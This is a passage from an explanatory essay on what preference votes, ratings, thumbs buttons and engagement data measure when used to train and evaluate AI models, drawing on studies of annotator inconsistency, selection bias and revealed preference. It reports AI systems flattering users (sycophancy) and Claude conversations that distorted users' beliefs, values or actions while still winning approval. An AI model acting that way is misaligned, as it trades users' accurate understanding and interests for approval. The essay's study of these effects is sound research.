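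If the votes follow the order of the answers or the surface wording of the question, the model learns from the layout of the task. A non-attitude, an answer from someone with no view at all, is a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 research, in which people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed two AI datasets, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Those annotators gave ratings, so the figure may not apply to comparisons.

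### Rating and comparing the same AI answers

Bansal and colleagues ran a similar test on AI answers. Human annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4. These are the results for 500 pairs, as percentages of all pairs:

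| | Compared as equal | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Rated answer 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Rated answer 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods agreed on 40.6 per cent of pairs. That is not much better than chance, since two unrelated sets of judgements with the same totals would agree on about 33 per cent. Most of the disagreements were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner in 45 per cent of pairs. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent of pairs, about a third of those where both produced a winner.

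The format may not have caused the disagreement, because different people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found that they matched 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side had called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table match about 63 per cent of the time. The human figures are therefore roughly what we would expect from ordinary disagreement between people if the format had no effect.

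GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was also used as an annotator. It both rated and compared the responses in about 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and comparisons agreed on only 42 per cent of them. Differences between people can't explain this disagreement, though an AI model may not respond to the format as people do.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the format affected which system looked better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared these picks with answers from a third model. The system trained on comparisons won 45.1 per cent of the time and the one trained on ratings 39.2 per cent. This advantage disappeared when the judges rated the answers instead. The two systems then beat the untrained model by 4.3 and 5 percentage points, a difference too small to mean much with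 553 prompts.

The annotators' explanations suggest why the format might matter, but they don't show a consistent bias. For one pair of answers, the people comparing preferred the denser one, while the people rating marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. For another pair, the people rating favoured density and the people comparing favoured accuracy. One possible reason is that comparing two answers draws attention to their differences. An annotator who sees both answers about resigning will notice that only one mentions savings, while someone who rates the encouraging answer alone may never think of savings.

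### Length, layout and tone

Qualities other than substance may also affect a vote. In Bansal and colleagues' data, preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones and used no more distinct words. But the researchers had capped the answers at roughly 100 words, which left little room for length to matter. On a leaderboard, where answers can run to many paragraphs, analysts can estimate its effect by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

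P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + β × (length of A − length of B))

Here r is each model's strength. If β is above zero, longer answers win more often than the models' strengths alone would predict. The same method works for the number of headings or bullet points.

The estimate is hard to interpret because an answer may be longer for a good reason. The cautious answer about resigning needs an extra sentence to suggest finding two regular clients first, and a voter who values that suggestion will seem to prefer length. Votes on websites raise the same problem. Chi and colleagues describe code getting longer as a known problem when developers train models with reward models that see only code. But Code Arena's users judge the finished site, so if they favour sites with longer code, it is probably because of what the extra code does.

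Tone and assertiveness raise the same difficulty. An annotator who can't check a tax rule may take a confident tone as a sign that the answer is right, but confident answers may also be right more often. A correlation between tone and votes can't separate these possibilities, though an experiment that varies only the tone could.

### What a forced choice hides

Annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study called the two responses equal in 30.9 per cent of comparisons. Many datasets contain no ties, either because the interface doesn't allow them or because the developers remove them. The standard Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training, and Chi and colleagues removed them from the Code Arena votes.

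If annotators can't call a tie, those with no preference have to vote anyway. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) score a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and assume that people with no preference pick at random. If the average vote is μ (mu), the share of votes for A is (1 + μ) / 2. They prove that two other quantities can vary without changing that share. One is α (alpha), the share of responses in which the person has no preference. The other is τ (tau), the lasting disagreement between people, measured as the variance of their individual average votes.

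Suppose annotators split evenly between the two answers about resigning. At least three situations would produce that result, and they differ only if the developer asks people twice or lets them abstain:

| What lies behind the even split | Two different people disagree | One person's two votes disagree | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
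| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the first two percentages in each row is always τ / 2. A developer can therefore detect lasting disagreement by repeating questions and missing preferences by letting people abstain, but needs both methods to tell all three situations apart. The researchers confirmed this on simulated data, but real people may remember their first vote and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

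The problem also affects clear majorities. If 75 per cent of votes go to the encouraging answer, three-quarters of the annotators may firmly prefer it, or half may prefer it while the other half have no preference and split evenly.

The result is more misleading if people without a preference don't pick at random. Suppose a quarter of the annotators think the encouraging answer gives better advice, a quarter think the cautious one does, and half think the advice is equally good. If everyone in the undecided half picks the warmer answer, the encouraging one again gets 75 per cent. Tone would then have turned an even split over the advice into a three-to-one majority without changing anyone's opinion of it.

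Even with an option to abstain, pairwise comparisons don't distinguish indifferent annotators from torn ones. An indifferent annotator finds the answers equally good. A torn annotator finds one answer kinder and the other safer, and doesn't know how to weigh kindness against safety. A small improvement to one answer can help tell them apart. If someone corrects a typing error in the kinder answer, the indifferent annotator has a reason to choose it, but the torn annotator will probably still be torn.

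## What ratings, thumbs and emoji reactions measure

A rating lets someone judge one answer without choosing between two. If an annotator finds one answer about resigning kinder and the other safer, they can give both 70 out of 100. Chatbot users mostly rate answers to their own questions, using a thumb or an emoji after reading the answer.

A rating looks closer to "liking" than a vote does, because a user who clicks thumbs-up has already had whatever pleasure the answer gave. As with a vote, the click doesn't get them any more of it. But a rat's face reacts without prompting while the sugar is still in its mouth, whereas a user has to notice a feeling, decide to report it with the button, and then bother to click.

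### From a feeling to a rating

Memory has little effect on a rating if the user gives it right after reading the answer, but more if they give it at the end of a long conversation, because remembered enjoyment depends mostly on the most intense moment and the last one.

People also use scales differently. Suppose two users enjoy the encouraging answer equally, but one rates it 80 because they never go higher, while the other gives 95 to anything that pleases them. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing each rating with the same person's average. This works for an annotator who rates hundreds of answers, but not for a user who rates only one. Thumbs have the same problem, because one user may click thumbs-up for any adequate answer and another only for an outstanding one.

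A thumbs button comes without a question, so each user decides what a click means. Some may also click out of politeness. The user with the catering plan may click thumbs-up to say thank you for the resignation letter, as they would thank a shop assistant. Emoji reactions are just as ambiguous. Meta has trained a model to predict heart reactions, but a heart can mean that the user loved the answer, was grateful for it or was saying goodbye.

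### Who chooses to respond

Annotators are paid to rate every answer, but users can ignore the buttons, and those who click them may differ from those who don't. Anthropic, whose Claude chatbot has thumbs buttons, says that people are more likely to rate conversations that are notably helpful or bad, so its feedback probably contains too many of both. Clicking also shares the full conversation with Anthropic, which may put off users who discussed something private, even though it is shared anonymously.

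A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let p be the share of users who were pleased, a the chance that a pleased user clicks, and b the chance that a displeased user clicks:

share of thumbs-up = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose half of 1,000 users are pleased and half are displeased, and 4 per cent of the pleased users click thumbs-up while 1 per cent of the displeased users click thumbs-down. The company receives 20 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, so approval appears to be 80 per cent although only half the users are pleased. If half of the displeased users who would have clicked close the window instead, approval rises to 89 per cent although no one's opinion has changed.

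*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and found that 79.8 per cent had a thumbs-up. The monthly figure rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Claude's answers may have improved, but a change in which users left ratings could have produced the same rise.

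### Ratings with no preference behind them

Even when everybody has to respond, some people may have no opinion to report. Survey researchers have found that such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this also happens in AI feedback, and they place responses on a spectrum by how much each reveals about a person's values.

Responses range from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing, through constructed preferences to genuine preferences. Genuine preferences stay stable over time and when the question is reworded, predict behaviour, and fit with the person's related views. Ghafouri and colleagues add a category for measurement artifacts, which occur when the measurement process goes wrong, for example because the annotator misread the task.

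The researchers looked for these categories in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is, both on scales up to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

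Both figures include differences that may have been reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers to identical prompts, so in the others the person may have been responding to a real difference. The PRISM share also depends heavily on which pairs count as similar, and is 54.9 per cent in a wider count of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix. The PluriHarms researchers thought some of the paired requests differed in harmfulness. For instance, one request was about how a school records pupils' grades, while its partner was about pupils' personal details more broadly. By the definitions in the appendix, the annotator gave the higher score to the request the researchers also considered worse in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs.

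Three PluriHarms pairs are better evidence because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The strictest test used exact repeats in PRISM, where the same person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by hand:

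| Category | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

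The researchers sorted the ratings mainly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They couldn't think of a preference that would lead someone to rate the same greeting at both ends of the scale, so they called those ratings non-attitudes. The reply about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive, so they assumed the annotator had noticed a different side of it each time.

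The 57 per cent figure for non-attitudes covers only the 44 cases in the table, all of which were included because their scores disagreed. The paper doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among people who rated an answer the same way twice. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes, partly because the researchers treated generic content as a sign that no preference was plausible. They accept that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same from outside. The person who rated the greeting may also have had a view each time but judged the greeting against whatever they had just read.

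Ratings of the two answers about resigning are less likely to be non-attitudes, because most people care about money and work. But they could easily be constructed preferences. An annotator might give the encouraging answer 85 when thinking about how miserable the user's job sounds, but 55 when thinking about the rent.

### Inattention and ordinary noise

Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings, and it probably accounts for some of them. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that whoever gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the prompt hadn't read it. But they argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. Inconsistency also varies with the wording and type of content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

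Another objection is that random errors cancel out when a developer averages many ratings, or that a better statistical model could absorb them. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a model with one kind of noise would treat a rating with no information in the same way as one that is informative under a particular wording. They also argue that the errors in PluriHarms lean in one direction. To show this, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

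inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the person rated requests on the same theme more alike than chance would predict. Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. If the less consistent annotators are also more lenient, averaging won't cancel their effect.

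The researchers then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". The main text gives the share of reversed verdicts as 18.6 per cent, while the appendix gives counts. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

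The ratio is weaker evidence of non-attitudes than the repeated greeting, because it compares ratings of different requests. Someone who considers one privacy question trivial and another dangerous can have a high ratio without changing their mind. The flipped verdicts show that the result depends on which annotators a developer keeps, but they don't show that the removed ratings were meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing those ratings would produce a better reward model. A developer couldn't easily screen out annotators with high ratios in advance, because age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

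### Approval of conversations that could mislead

An answer can get a sincere and stable rating without having done the user any good. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. An answer to the user with the catering plan could distort their beliefs if it confirmed that four months of savings are plenty. It could distort their values if it ruled that courage matters more than security and they adopted this view. It could distort their actions if it supplied a resignation letter that they sent without thinking it over.

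Sharma and colleagues had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 rate each of these risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, although this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. In about 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, severe risks occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate or severe risks were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in roughly 8 per cent of them.

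The researchers then applied the same ratings to conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average of 79.8 per cent, for beliefs, values and actions alike. The difference was at most about 20 percentage points, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent. This result counts against the idea that users generally notice these risks and mark them down. It doesn't show that users preferred the risky answers to safer ones, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same message. Pleased users may also be especially willing to click after an emotional conversation.

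Users approved less than average of conversations with signs that they had already acted against their own values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the AI's influence. This excluded anyone who sent a drafted message and was delighted with the result, so low approval was almost guaranteed. It therefore doesn't show that people rate advice accurately once they have tried it.

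Distorted beliefs were the exception. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, gave more thumbs-up than average. Here too, selection partly explains the result, because one sign of an adopted belief was an appreciative remark such as "you've opened my eyes". The finding is still plausible, since a person who doesn't know a belief is false has no reason to blame the answer that encouraged it. Even if the user with the catering plan later finds the savings were too small, they may never return to change the rating.

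Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, another name for a reward model, favoured answers that took over a user's judgement. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers invented 360 conversations that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. Choosing from more answers favours whatever the model scores highly, much as training on its scores would. The share of answers that took over the user's judgement neither rose nor fell substantially. So although users seemed to favour such answers, the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

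In one of these conversations, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten asked the AI to decide what they should do next. The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that ordered them to eat and then work for 45 minutes. It gave −0.14 to an answer with much the same advice that ended by asking what seemed more doable. If the scores work as in the Bradley-Terry formula, they correspond to about a 73 per cent chance that a person would choose the first answer. The user had asked for a decision, so it is debatable whether the first answer was worse. The researchers also admit that the AI they used to classify the answers sometimes put similar answers in different categories for no apparent reason.

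### Ratings of flattering answers

Researchers can separate the effect of an answer from the effect of who receives it by assigning answers at random. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the writer of an online forum post about a personal conflict in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

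Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the response and how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. They also rated their trust in it, with separate items for performance (whether it was capable and dependable, for example) and for morality (whether it was truthful and had integrity). The average ratings were higher for the sycophantic AI on every measure:

| What participants rated | Increase, imagined conflict | Increase, own conflict |
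|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in the model's performance | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in the model's morality | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% | 13% |

These questions are about different states. Rating quality requires an evaluative judgement, while trust is a belief about the model. Rating the likelihood of using it again means predicting one's own behaviour, and that prediction could come from a cognitive desire for more advice or from expecting to enjoy it. None of the questions was about how pleasant the reply was to read. A good overall impression could also have raised all four ratings, just as a teacher's warmth made students find his accent attractive.

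The table doesn't show that flattery affects people's plans to return more than their opinion of the answer, because the plausible ranges for the two effects overlap too much. For people discussing their own conflicts, the plausible range for the increase was 0.27 to 0.66 points on quality and 0.33 to 0.88 points on returning, both on seven-point scales.

The comparison was also quite extreme. In the chat experiment, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have been giving low ratings to a hostile chatbot as much as rewarding a flattering one. A fairer comparison for advice about resigning would be an answer that takes the catering plan seriously but still warns about the savings, and neither experiment tested anything like it.

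People who got the sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right, by 62 per cent for imagined conflicts and 25 per cent for their own. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 and 10 per cent. The replies were probably bad guidance for the imagined conflicts, because outsiders had judged the person whom participants imagined being to be at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel more confident. Participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as others described the critical one in similar terms, which suggests that many sincerely took agreement for good judgement.

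The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment with 801 people. The researchers told some of them that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, though AI had written all the replies. What they were told made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The effects of sycophancy were stronger in people who considered the adviser objective.

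Tone had a more limited effect than agreement. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also wrote each reply in a neutral style and in a warm, informal one. The warm style didn't change people's judgement of the conflict or their willingness to repair it. Agreement strengthened their intention to return, but by less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral. Participants gave all these ratings immediately after reading the reply or finishing the chat, and the researchers didn't track whether they came back.

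## What engagement data measure

A company can see from its logs when users come back to its chatbot, so it doesn't have to ask them whether they will. These engagement data also cover the many users who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Treating the logs as a measure of what users value assumes that people do what they prefer, so anything they use more must be worth more to them. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that most online platforms rely on it. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

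Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach.

### Why people use something more

Engagement looks closer to "wanting" than a vote or a thumbs-up does, because it involves pursuing a reward. The user has to send another message to get another answer, much as a rat has to work for sugar.

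Some survey evidence supports this. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, asked 240 people, mostly students, about their urges to use these sites and their enjoyment of them. How often people checked their main account correlated at 0.57 with their urges but only 0.02 with their enjoyment. For time spent per day, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.14. All of these measures were self-reported, so they cover only urges that people notice, and the correlations don't show that the urges caused the checking.

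An experiment that measured effort instead found less sign of a special pull. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) had 95 young adults repeatedly choose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok or Netflix. Participants were about equally willing to work for either, but they liked TikTok less. The gap between wanting and liking TikTok therefore came from low liking rather than high wanting.

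In a second experiment, about half of the 235 participants had said they felt addicted to TikTok. Those who felt addicted were no more willing to work for it than the others, and they enjoyed it more. Gunschera and colleagues conclude that incentive sensitization probably doesn't explain such use. However, Netflix may also have a strong pull, so comparing it with TikTok doesn't show that either pull is weak.

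The second experiment also tested for habit, which psychologists identify by whether a behaviour continues after its result has lost value. When the researchers made TikTok grey and silent, people liked it much less but were just as willing to work for it. This is what one would expect from habit, although people who felt addicted showed no more sign of it than the others. A chatbot user could also open the app every morning out of habit, without feeling an urge to use it or expecting much from it.

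People can also use a model more because they need it. The user with the catering plan might send twenty messages because a loan application is due tomorrow and has twenty questions. Or they might have no one else to ask, because they can't afford an accountant and their friends are asleep. In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), several computing students said they felt they had to use AI for their work, even when they didn't want to.

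Real value can also lengthen a session, as when the user works out a budget, or shorten it. If the user reads the warning about savings, closes the window and phones two possible clients, the log records only one message.

### How a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues modeled two of these causes, real value and an impulse to continue. A user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. For a chatbot, each item could be one answer. The user's reflective system decides whether to start a session and gets an average value v from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Otherwise, it loses interest for the rest of the session.

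The impulsive system reacts only to the item the user has just seen. With probability p, that item makes the user continue straight to the next one, even if the reflective system would have led them to stop. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have done with the time instead.

The user goes through 1/(1 − q) items on average while the reflective system is interested. If q is 0.8, for example, the chance of losing interest after each item is one in five, so the average is five items. Each item is worth v − W to the user, so the total averages (v − W)/(1 − q).

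The user would then like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to draw them on. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The average number of extra items is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). These items have no value to the reflective system and still cost W each. Adding the two parts of the session gives:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

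expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero. These are the results with v at 3 and W at 1:

| | q | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Stopping is harder | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Stopping is harder still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

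A company that sees its average session grow from five items to ten can't tell whether it has doubled the value of a visit or halved it. Testing the change on millions of users would only measure the average length more precisely.

Suppose the company can change only p. Each increase makes sessions longer as long as people keep visiting, and they keep visiting until the utility of a visit falls below zero. The longest sessions therefore occur where utility is exactly zero. In the example, this happens at p = 10/11, where the user gains 10 from the first five items and loses 10 from the next ten. If p rises any further, the user quits, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly collapse.

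A higher p isn't always bad, because items that make it hard to stop may also be more valuable. Suppose v rises steadily from 3 to 3.8 as p goes from 0 to 1. Utility then peaks at 11 when p = 0.5 and the user views six items, so some increase in engagement is good for the user. But the longest sessions, of almost 19 items, still give the user zero utility.

The model can also represent a lack of alternatives, as a low W. If a user's time elsewhere is worth only 0.5, their utility at p = 10/11 is 2.5/0.2 − 10 × 0.5 = 7.5, so they would keep visiting after p had risen enough to make others quit. Their sessions would be as long as anyone else's at the same p and q, because W affects only whether people visit.

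The two systems in the model are different from the brain processes behind "wanting" and "liking". Kleinberg and colleagues call them "system 1" and "system 2" but say they don't rely on the psychological meaning of those names. "Wanting", habit or a moment of pleasure could each lead a user to the next item and contribute to p. The value v could come from pleasure or from a completed budget.

The model also treats the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a philosophical choice, not a finding. It keeps p constant however often the user returns, so it leaves out the growth of "wanting" that incentive sensitization predicts.

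### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

If revealed preference were a good assumption, people should say they prefer the feeds they use more. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

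Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. But participants preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference compared with how much their answers varied. They rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than unranked ones.

The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers feel better, because they thought a company that tests what brings people back would end up promoting pleasant content. Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, by 0.27, and sadder and more anxious. Almost any strong reaction may be enough to keep someone on a site.

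The study didn't record how long each participant spent on each tweet, so it can't show that individuals lingered over tweets they would rather not see. Its participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

People's stated preferences are an imperfect guide too. When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see them, the selection became less angry and less partisan, though the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side.

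### Using an app more than one intended

People can also show by their actions that they use something too much. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers wanted to measure self-control problems, in which people plan to use an app less but fail to, and habit formation, in which using an app now leads people to use it more later.

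To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, compared with a control group. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This kind of habit isn't necessarily harmful, since people may use something more because they have learned to get more out of it.

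To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Limits took effect the next day, and the tool blocked an app once its limit was reached. 89 per cent used the tool without being paid to, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

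Scrolling past one's intended limit and paying for a tool to prevent it are both choices, so the revealed-preference assumption that choices show what people prefer isn't enough to determine which of the two shows what the person prefers.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would have used the apps 31 per cent less on average, or 48 minutes less a day. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

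The estimate comes from one sample of volunteers early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and the tool might have had less effect without that help. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), adds that people seem only partly aware of their self-control problems, so asking them might not reveal the full extent.

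People can overuse apps and still get value from them. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cost users about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year for all American social media users. Estimates of the value Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Participants who cut their use reported better concentration but no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction.

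Total use also doesn't show which parts people regret. Guo, Xu and Fu (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, took a screenshot every five seconds for a week on 17 Android users' phones and compared the screenshots with what the users said about their use. Participants regretted unintended use more than intended use. They were most likely to regret looking at comments and algorithmically recommended posts. They often opened an app to message somebody and ended up browsing, which made them regret the session slightly more.

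The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can judge two equally long sessions differently depending on what they had meant to do. However, regret is a later judgement, and it could come from guilt about wasting time even if they enjoyed the session.

### Whether people come back

Someone may scroll past midnight on impulse, but returning for months seems more likely to reflect real value. In *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta propose using return visits instead of clicks or viewing time to estimate what users value. In their model, every visit raises the chance of another for a while. The increase has an impulsive part, which fades quickly, and a part that comes from the visit's usefulness, which fades slowly:

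rate of visits = base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit, a₁ is how strongly that visit appealed to impulse, and a₂ is how useful it was. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. In most simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect has fallen to about 2 per cent of its starting size and the useful effect to 37 per cent.

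Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform with enough data on when people return could separate the effects of usefulness and impulse. They confirmed this on simulated users. Choosing content by its estimated usefulness gave those users the most usefulness possible in the simulation, while choosing it by engagement gave them about half as much, even when usefulness and impulse were only slightly opposed. The method failed when the two effects faded at the same speed.

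Agarwal and colleagues generated all these data from their own model, so the results don't show that real users behave this way. Their method separates short-lived effects from lasting ones, and they assume that the lasting ones reflect value. But an addictive drug can also keep people coming back for years. They don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and they accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They still expect return visits to be a better guide to value than clicks, on average, and cite earlier evidence that people stay longer with platforms they find useful.

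In Ihssen and Wadsley's survey, how often people checked a site was almost unrelated to how much they enjoyed it, which gives some reason to doubt that engagement data measure value. But checking a site every fifteen minutes is different from still using it after a year, and enjoyment is only one kind of value.

Return visits may also be a worse measure of advice than of entertainment. The user with the catering plan may not need to ask again after a good answer about savings, but may come back every day for help with the consequences if a bad answer leads them to resign too soon.

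### Chatbot use that people regret or can't control

Evidence on regretted chatbot use comes mainly from people's own accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed teenagers' posts about Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. The most common theme was a conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about using it so much. Fifteen posts (4.7 per cent) described quitting and later returning. The students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* described their addiction to AI as a loss of control rather than enjoyment.

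These accounts resemble "wanting" without "liking", but guilt about cheating or wasting time could produce similar descriptions. They also can't show how common the problem is, since people who are happy with a chatbot have less reason to write about overusing it.

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), some users describe quitting deliberately after they noticed that AI was harming their mental health or daily life. In a log, they look the same as people who got what they needed and had no reason to return.

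Regret over time spent also differs from regret over actions influenced by AI, which Sharma and colleagues looked for in Claude conversations. Under their instructions for classifying conversations, a remark such as "why do I keep doing this" was not enough by itself.

Surveys show more clearly how dependence relates to the amount of use. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who said they felt dependent used chatbots more often than the others, and their use had grown more. They also agreed more strongly that chatbots made their lives easier and improved their abilities. Most did not say they used chatbots to manage their feelings, although they were less likely than the others to reject the idea completely. So frequent use and a sense of dependence can both accompany real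 usefulness.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) emphasise emotional use instead. They surveyed 114 adults about why they used AI, and a year later asked them about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People with stronger motives of any kind, including learning and finding information, reported more problematic use later. What they used AI for explained much more of this link than how often they used it. The link was strongest for people who used AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties.

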